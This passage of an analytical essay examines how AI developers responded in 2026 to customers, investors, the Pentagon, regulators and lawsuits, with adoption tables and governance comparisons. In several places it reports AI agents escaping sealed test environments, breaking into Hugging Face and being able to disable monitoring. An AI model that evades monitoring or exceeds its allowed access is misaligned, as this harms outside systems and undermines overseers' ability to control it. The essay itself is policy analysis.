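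Anthropic paused some of its work in April 2026 and again in August, but it chose when to stop and when to start again. Critics had wanted a rule that would have taken that choice away. A company that sees itself as the responsible one may be especially reluctant to accept such a rule.

### Whether the warnings hurt everyone

A developer that talks about its fears may also damage the reputation of the whole industry. If Anthropic says AI could be catastrophic, people may well trust OpenAI and Meta less too, and Meta gets no credit for candour. METR's November report was about one company, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read it as evidence about how quickly AI in general might escape human control. Public warnings also give the advocacy groups suing Anthropic and other developers evidence of what the companies knew.

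Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. In February it said this had mostly not happened, which suggests that its warnings had not yet done the industry much harm in Washington. The accidents of the following summer probably did more harm, and would have done so whatever Anthropic had said beforehand.

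## Do customers, investors and government buyers care about safety reputation?

Customers, investors and government buyers are the outsiders who can withhold the most money from a company. In 2026 they had many safety failures to react to, including the break-ins during tests and a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok.

### Business customers

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told *Fortune* that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world also needs such models to avoid disaster. If he is right, customers will reward a careful developer even if they never think about catastrophe.

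Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, publishes some of the best figures on what businesses buy. It can see which AI companies its customers pay, and it doesn't sell a competing chatbot, though it does get publicity from the figures. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also presents them in its FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The table gives the share of Ramp's business customers that paid each AI company in a given month.

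| Paid during the month | April 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| xAI | not given | 4.1% | 6.3% |

The April figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, and the rest come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a letter by Ramp's economist. The figures count paying companies, not money spent, and most of Ramp's customers are American. The letter gives no share for Gemini, and payment records would probably understate it because Google builds Gemini into products that businesses already buy.

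Despite the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both had far more paying businesses in October than in April. xAI had the lowest safety score of the five developers that summer, yet its share of businesses grew by more than half in one month. Kharazian calls xAI the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He compares its rise to Anthropic's and credits a good coding product, a popular agent and a lot of computing power.

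These companies may still have lost some customers over safety, since nobody knows how fast they would have grown without the accidents. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45% over three months. But Mowshowitz blames the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's and problems with how long it keeps customers' data, not the break-ins. In the spring, Kharazian named cost, outages and complaints that Claude was getting worse as the main threats to Anthropic's lead.

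Businesses clearly care about data protection and reliability, which are safety issues of a kind. A customer is harmed directly if a supplier leaks its files or an AI agent deletes its records. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the customer suffers no more than everyone else, and switching suppliers would hardly change the risk. Preventing misuse can even conflict with customers' desire for confidentiality, because a developer that wants to catch people misusing its models has a reason to keep records of what customers type.

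A survey could separate these motives by asking buyers to choose between two developers that offer the same model at the same price but have different safety records. The large adoption surveys measure how many organisations use AI, but not how they choose a supplier. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey's 2026 survey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations' use of AI, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation used it regularly in at least one part of the business.

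The effect on revenue also depends on which customers leave. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these are technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital. The two companies would lose about 10% of this revenue if half of the other 99% left over a safety scandal, or if one in eight of the top 1% left (assuming that these top firms spend similar amounts). A campaign that persuades thousands of ordinary businesses to leave could therefore reduce revenue less than the loss of a few large customers whose engineering managers dislike the latest model.

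Two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says they are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, so one of the customers best placed to punish Anthropic over safety may own the developer with the weakest safety grade. Large customers in general showed no sign of leaving. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge and disclosed the break-ins, but Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900.

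Customers may come to care more as AI spreads beyond programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, but customer service teams' share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. A chatbot that insults or misleads the public embarrasses the business that runs it, so customer service teams have more reason to ask how a model behaves. A developer that loses the public's trust might also lose business customers later. Anthropic told investors that people who like Claude at home often persuade their employers to buy it.

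### Listing documents

Before a company can sell shares to the public in the United States, it must describe the risks that could hurt investors. SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, after buying xAI, the developer of Grok. In its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing document, SpaceX warned that harmful or offensive output from Grok could bring investigations, legal liability and "brand, reputational or competitive harm".

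SpaceX offered Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, despite knowing that they could damage its reputation. It said the modes could also lead to a "user or advertiser backlash", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*. Musk had defended the permissive approach a couple of months earlier, saying that Grok's image tool would allow whatever an R-rated film could show.

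The losses SpaceX could quantify were legal. By December 2025 it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, only part of it for complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. It also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries into the images, and said this had happened before, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

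At least one investor group, the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, objected that SpaceX's description of xAI left out staff departures and Musk's March remark that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Its concern was the value of the business. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that the group wanted to know whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX had recorded in its accounts.

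Anthropic warned its investors at much greater length than SpaceX did, with 93 pages of risks out of 335 against SpaceX's 38 out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that its models might advance faster than its safeguards, that AI could threaten humanity, and that a serious accident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, including its own. If so, even investors in a careful company have a reason to care how safe its rivals are, though they can do little about it.

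The extra pages don't prove that Anthropic is more candid. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A long list also helps protect a company from shareholders who later say they weren't warned.

Investors were not put off. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI for the first time. It was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. Investors may have been buying the revenue growth and ignoring the warnings. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety, to look as much like a normal business as possible. Yet its founders also told investors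 that Anthropic was "a deeply values-driven organization". Investors may like a developer with a reputation for care as long as that care costs the company little.

### What companies disclose about AI incidents

Investors can hardly react to a harm that a company never mentions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how often American-listed companies warn about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause, using 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. The OECD runs one of the databases, which groups news reports. It counted the Grok case as an incident partly because of SpaceX's own listing document (OECD, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, 2026).

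For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had published filings both before and after. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the warnings in those filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned of the type that the incident involved. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had warned investors about the first type of harm both before and after the incident, but had never warned them about the second.

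In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies had warned beforehand of the type of risk involved in 1% of the harms to society. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents would have given 29%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

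Companies rarely told investors about a particular incident. They reported 1.7% of the incidents, and after about another 1% they rewrote a warning to mention the product or the harm. Much of the wording is generic. In January 2026 Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", and SpaceX's listing document uses the same phrase with "hallucinations" added.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harm to other people mainly when it is likely to cost the company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. This fits business customers' distinction between catastrophe and reliability. A company may also omit an incident because it is tiny compared with the company's revenue. The study doesn't separate the two explanations because its data cover disclosures but not costs.

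The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it stayed at 96% for harms to society from 2024 onwards. The study relied on language models for most of the sorting, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. It left out unlisted companies, which is a large gap here because OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and Anthropic and X were also among the companies with the most incidents.

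### Shareholder votes

Investors who keep their shares can vote on proposals at a company's annual meeting. In 2024 some shareholders at Meta and Alphabet proposed that the companies report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI, and about one vote in six at each company was in favour. Such votes are normally advisory, so even a majority would not have forced either company to act.

The result understates support among outside investors. If a founder opposed to a proposal held 60% of the votes and the proposal got 17%, then about 43% of the other votes supported it. The company could still report an overwhelming defeat. Votes like these are probably most useful for getting a complaint into the newspapers. They also concerned misinformation, which investors had already seen hurt social media companies.

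### The Pentagon dispute

Governments differ from other customers because a single government can be a very large buyer and also regulate its supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argued that the law already limits surveillance and weapons, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could assemble legally bought data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law did not adequately address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic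 refused the demand.

President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. The label threatened more than one contract because it gave other companies that sell to the Pentagon a reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic challenged it in court. The government also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the Commerce Department lifted those restrictions only in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting.

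OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman said it included limits on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But it allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and critics argued that OpenAI was relying on the same laws that Anthropic considered inadequate. Many people thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival that was being punished for its principles.

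On 2 March, three days after the announcement, Altman said OpenAI had been wrong to rush and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon agreed to new wording that barred the deliberate use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data the government had bought. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need another contract change before using the models.

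This was a quick response to criticism, and more specific than a reassuring post. OpenAI probably gave up little, since the Pentagon accepted the wording and OpenAI kept the contract. The angriest critics wanted OpenAI to refuse the work until the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms, but OpenAI did not do so.

The Pentagon's willingness to amend OpenAI's contract leaves it unclear why it punished Anthropic. If it could accept a limit on surveillance, it may have objected partly to a supplier that argued in public. Alternatively, the wording may have mattered. OpenAI's terms kept the general permission for lawful uses, while Anthropic wanted exceptions that would hold even if the law changed. Only the negotiators know how far apart the two companies' terms were.

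Either way, the government punished one developer for being too cautious and was much less bothered by another that critics thought careless. In January 2026, while several countries were investigating the sexualised images or blocking Grok, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

The lost contract was small compared with Anthropic's other business. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, it would have been about 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue in February, roughly $14 billion. Annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, an automated news summary. The label could have cost Anthropic much more if other companies had stopped buying Claude, but the growth suggests that few did. A developer with slower growth or more government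 work might have given in.

Anthropic still treats the government's displeasure as a risk. It told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. SpaceX warned of a similar risk, that its relations with federal agencies could depend on which party holds power. Its shares fell after the Democrats' victories in the November elections, and Kharazian attributes the fall to Musk's closeness to the Trump administration. In both cases the government's opinion of the company seems to have depended more on politics than on safety.

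For the concession rule, this means that a developer may face losses whether or not it concedes. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it might have lost researchers and customers who had believed its promises. When critics want more caution and a buyer wants less, a company may disappoint the critics without ignoring them.

### Consumers who switched

The public reacted faster to the Pentagon dispute than to any of that year's safety tests or frameworks. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend.

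These figures sound larger than they are. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so a small number of angry users can multiply the total. Someone who deletes the app can keep using ChatGPT in a browser, and most users of a free app pay nothing. A daily count also doesn't measure how many people came back a month later.

Ramp's figures give a rough idea of how long any damage lasted among businesses. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, two months after the dispute. Refusing the Pentagon may have helped, but Anthropic's share had quadrupled over the previous year, so most of the rise probably had other causes. OpenAI's share in April was about the same as a year earlier. By October it had grown by more than eight percentage points, while the company's military contract was still widely known.

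Kharazian has said he has never seen a software industry in which newcomers can displace the leaders so quickly. Easy switching should help critics, because angry customers can leave right away. But it also makes losing customers less of a threat to the company, which can expect to win many of them back with its next good model.

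## How much of the response is fear of regulators?

A fine or a court order is harder to undo than a loss of customers, so officials may be able to get a company to change when its customers can't.

Companies may care what officials think of them because they fear penalties under existing laws, or because they want a say in future ones and need to look trustworthy to get it. Fear of penalties should produce changes that match the legal text and arrive near the compliance deadline. A wish for influence should produce signed pledges and public promises, especially while lawmakers are still deciding.

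### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI apply to the largest developers, including all five companies here.

| Law | Timing | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most advanced models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
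| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

A 3% European fine on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would come to about $1 billion. California can fine the company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, which is about what it takes in every 12 minutes. If companies fear SB 53, it is probably because of the publicity and lawsuits that could follow a violation.

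The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that by 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI had set out how its safety work matched the rules. The timing fits fear of penalties, but OpenAI may only have been describing work it already did.

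### Who signed the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. So a company had good reasons to sign even if it didn't care about its reputation.

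Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Meta refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was going in the wrong direction (Kroet, 2025).

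Meta's refusal didn't free it from the law, because a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Meta does seem willing to sign codes that match what it already does. In July 2026 it agreed to a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), the company's head of public policy for Europe, explains that this matched work Meta had been doing since February 2024. He also warns against showing people too many labels and adding to companies' regulatory burden.

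Signing the code's safety chapter was a poor guide to a company's safety work. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI, which had signed the chapter, got a D for its safety framework, while Meta, which had not, got a C-.

### Safety frameworks written for the law

The Future of Life Institute noticed that the five companies' frameworks became more complete as the legal deadlines approached. OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote separate documents to comply with the law.

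OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained in effect. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two and called the new framework "watered-down". The older policy commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability, covers models that only OpenAI's staff use, and provides for outside testing. The new framework omits the commitment to stop, applies mostly to released models, and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

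SB 53 penalises companies that break their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in the document that counts legally. OpenAI could reply that the law now makes some of its promises binding, which the Preparedness Framework never did. Which document guides OpenAI's decisions will only become clear when the two conflict.

Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53, and says much of it builds on practices it has followed since 2023. That is probably true, since the law borrowed from policies like Anthropic's. If so, the law's deadline explains when Anthropic published the framework, but hardly explains the practices in it.

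### Whether Meta improved because of the law

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows clear signs of the law. Several of its commitments closely follow SB 53:

- The law requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Meta promises to give authorities an internal-use risk report "as appropriate".
- The law requires an anonymous channel for staff who see a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, with updates for the person who reported it. Meta is developing such a channel and uses the same phrase.
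- Under the law, a company that redacts a published document has to justify the redaction. Meta promises to explain its redactions as far as it can.
- The law requires a yearly review of the framework, and Meta promises one.

Meta also says that it may publish further safety reports in response to "evolving regulatory requirements".

Other parts of the document go beyond SB 53. Meta promises to publish a specification of how each advanced model should behave, and to disclose changes in training that make a model's reasoning harder to follow. It added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks, alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Critics had asked developers for all of these things. Meta also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2026, which no law required.

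The law can't be the whole explanation, because xAI was subject to the same rules and its grade fell. The law seems to set a minimum for what companies write down. Meta improved in testing, policies and disclosure but not on current harms, and a company mostly preparing for SB 53 would show much the same pattern. But critics could still claim part of the credit, since some had campaigned for laws like it.

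### The dispute over OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring shows how much a state can get from a company that needs its agreement. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into an ordinary company whose investors could hold shares with no cap on their profits. Because a charity controlled that arm, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop the plan.

The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) that it had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's first plan and then the revised one. The investigation therefore began in the spring of 2024, months before OpenAI announced in December that its board was reconsidering the structure. OpenAI cited both civic leaders and the attorneys general when it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The length of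 the investigation suggests that the attorneys general mattered at least as much as the civic leaders, because the company was under legal scrutiny throughout the public argument.

OpenAI made 20 concessions to the two states, according to Not For Private Gain. It agreed that directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

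The committee has twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed, and nobody at the company resisted, according to testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain still regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. In September 2026, it found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI also had not yet named a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, though it had until late October to do so.

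Many of the critics wanted the states to block the restructuring, and the states didn't. But the critics helped put the question before officials who could make OpenAI bargain. Without those officials, OpenAI would have had much less reason to agree to binding terms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, the first suit by a state over the AI break-ins, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Eight other states had sued OpenAI the month before over harm to ChatGPT's users.

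The state makes two claims under general laws not written for AI. It says that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or many people.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

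California is asking a court to make OpenAI test its models safely, repay money gained through unfair practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted the people OpenAI misled. Either way, the testing order and the surrender of profits could cost OpenAI far more than the fixed penalties.

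According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. The company pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new system for disclosing incidents, and promised to keep working with the state.

OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed break-ins during tests and California had not sued them over those incidents. But OpenAI's was the largest and involved about 700 agents over two and a half days. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The other companies' answers to any similar questions aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether California singled out OpenAI or responded to a difference in its conduct.

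California's deception claim against OpenAI depends on what the company had told people about its monitoring and its sealed test environments. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should fix their problems, but their lawyers may well advise them to say less.

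OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI said only that the assessments also supported its commitments to the White House. Four agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the suit didn't cause them. The investigation before the suit could have, and OpenAI may have chosen the date to soften the news of the suit.

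California has financial reasons to be careful with AI developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. The terms Bonta had negotiated a year earlier included keeping OpenAI in California. A developer that can threaten to move also has bargaining power, although that didn't prevent the suit.

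### The White House Accord

At the end of September 2026, developers came under pressure from several sources within about two days. California served its subpoena, and the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies' safety practices. The commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it too could use a company's safety promises as evidence. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

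Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
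4. set up an independent board committee that receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

The government doesn't appoint the auditors or tell them how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

All five developers signed the same text, including xAI, where the Future of Life Institute could find no meaningful safety team, and Meta, which had rejected a joint slowdown two weeks earlier. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of which companies respond to criticism. The companies may have signed mainly because a promise nobody can enforce carries little risk, or because refusing a president in public carries a lot.

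The accord could also help the companies influence the law. Members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models. Companies that already pay for audits of their own choosing can argue that such a law is unnecessary, or that it should copy what they do. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the research organisation CSIS compared American state bills and found that the most demanding had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This gives developers a good reason to settle on a practice before lawmakers do.

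### Lobbying and political money

If a developer's safety promises are sincere, it should support at least some laws that would enforce them. The clearest early test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was tougher than SB 53 and would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm from their models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic got some changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said California should probably pass it, but the governor vetoed it.

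The usual contrast fails again here, since xAI's founder backed the strictest bill while OpenAI, whose mission is to make AI benefit everyone, opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be national, which is reasonable but also convenient when no national rules are close. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, when it was already doing much of what the law would require. Its support was consistent with its mission, but complying would also have been easier for Anthropic than for a rival with weaker practices.

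AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The group wants one national set of AI rules instead of different state laws, and it campaigned against the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta has set up super PACs to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours more AI regulation.

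Meta's spending is consistent with its public position that companies can regulate themselves. The gap between words and actions is larger at companies whose leaders warn about AI while opposing laws on it. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. It also observed that the pause option the companies called for would take effect only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time. No company had committed to going first or defined what would trigger a pause. Supporting such a proposal requires nothing of a company now and may get it a place in the negotiations.

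The Los Angeles Times quotes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. They use the comparison to argue for releasing AI widely, but drivers mostly wear seat belts because governments made them compulsory.

### Complaints that arrive before a decision

Suppose a company needs an official's approval for a deal worth $500 million to it, and thinks there is a 10% chance of refusal. A newspaper reports that the company released a model without a safety report. If the story raises the chance of refusal to 12%, the company's expected loss rises by $10 million, so it should publish a report that costs $2 million. With no approval pending, the same story might put off one recruit worth $1 million, so the company would do nothing.

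A small complaint can matter a great deal when an official has wide discretion over a large decision. It may give the official a reason to ask for more, or make a lenient decision harder to defend. State attorneys general are especially exposed to public opinion because voters elect most of them.

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI needed the two states not to object to its restructuring, and critics wrote to the officials who would decide. This suggests that the critics' influence would shrink once the states had agreed, except on matters covered by conditions in the agreement. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive the listing. If OpenAI needs official cooperation again, its critics may find it easier to get an answer from the company.

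A concession makes approval more likely when a company is asking for permission, but in a lawsuit the other side may present it as an admission that the earlier conduct was unsafe. As a defendant, OpenAI can still benefit from improving its safeguards, because a judge deciding whether to issue an order will want to know whether the danger continues. It has less reason, however, to explain publicly what went wrong, which is a large part of what its critics want to know.

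## Can a founder who controls the company ignore critics?

Courts and regulators can force a company to change no matter who owns its shares, but investors can do so only if they can outvote the person in charge. In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote, shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Many technology founders protect themselves from dismissal by keeping a special class of shares with ten votes each.

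### How voting control works

Let f be the fraction of a company's shares that the founder owns. If all of them carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one, the founder's share of the votes is

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten times as many votes as other shares, the founder has a majority of the votes after passing 1/11 of the shares, or about 9%. A founder with 13% of the shares has 60% of the votes, and one with 32% has 82%.

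Mark Zuckerberg is close to the 13% case. In 2025 he had about 61% of Meta's votes and roughly 13% of its shares. Outside investors regularly propose giving every share one vote, and the proposal fails every time. In recent years it has received about a quarter of all votes, which is about two-thirds of the votes that aren't Zuckerberg's.

Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the June listing at about 82.4%, nearly all of it from ten-vote Class B shares. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors on their own. The company said it would use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder.

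Outside shareholders had frustrated Musk at Tesla, where some sued and others campaigned for his dismissal. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* says the SpaceX structure fixes some of those problems for him. Under its rules, removing him as chief executive depends on his own votes. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Deccan Chronicle that such a provision is "not common", because boards can usually dismiss the chief executive and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to SpaceX in June to argue for one vote per share.

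At Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had a little over half the votes in 2025. Neither runs the company. They can replace the directors who oversee its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but only if they agree.

Voting control protects a founder's job but not the value of his shares. If a scandal took $10 billion off a company's value, a founder with 13% of the shares would lose $1.3 billion on paper. A hired chief executive with 0.1% would lose $10 million and possibly the job. So a controlling founder may have good financial reasons to listen to critics, even though nobody can make him.

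### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a body with a public purpose the power to choose directors.

| Company | Who has the most votes or the final say | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% of votes | Shareholders, so in practice Zuckerberg |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, about 82% of votes | Musk |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, a little over half between them | Shareholders, so in practice Page and Brin if they agree |
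| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, through special rights | The Foundation |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% between them | A trust elects four of seven, shareholders the rest |

The OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, so its power comes from its right to appoint and remove the directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has no block of votes to stop the Foundation from using that right. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. A Foundation director who considers a release unsafe may also have approved the company's business plan.

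The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That fits Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 prospectus, which is that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The co-founders have a thin majority, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk don't need anyone's agreement. If the seven co-founders held equal stakes, each would have about 7% of the votes, and one dissenter would leave the others with 43%, unless they have agreed to vote together.

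### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

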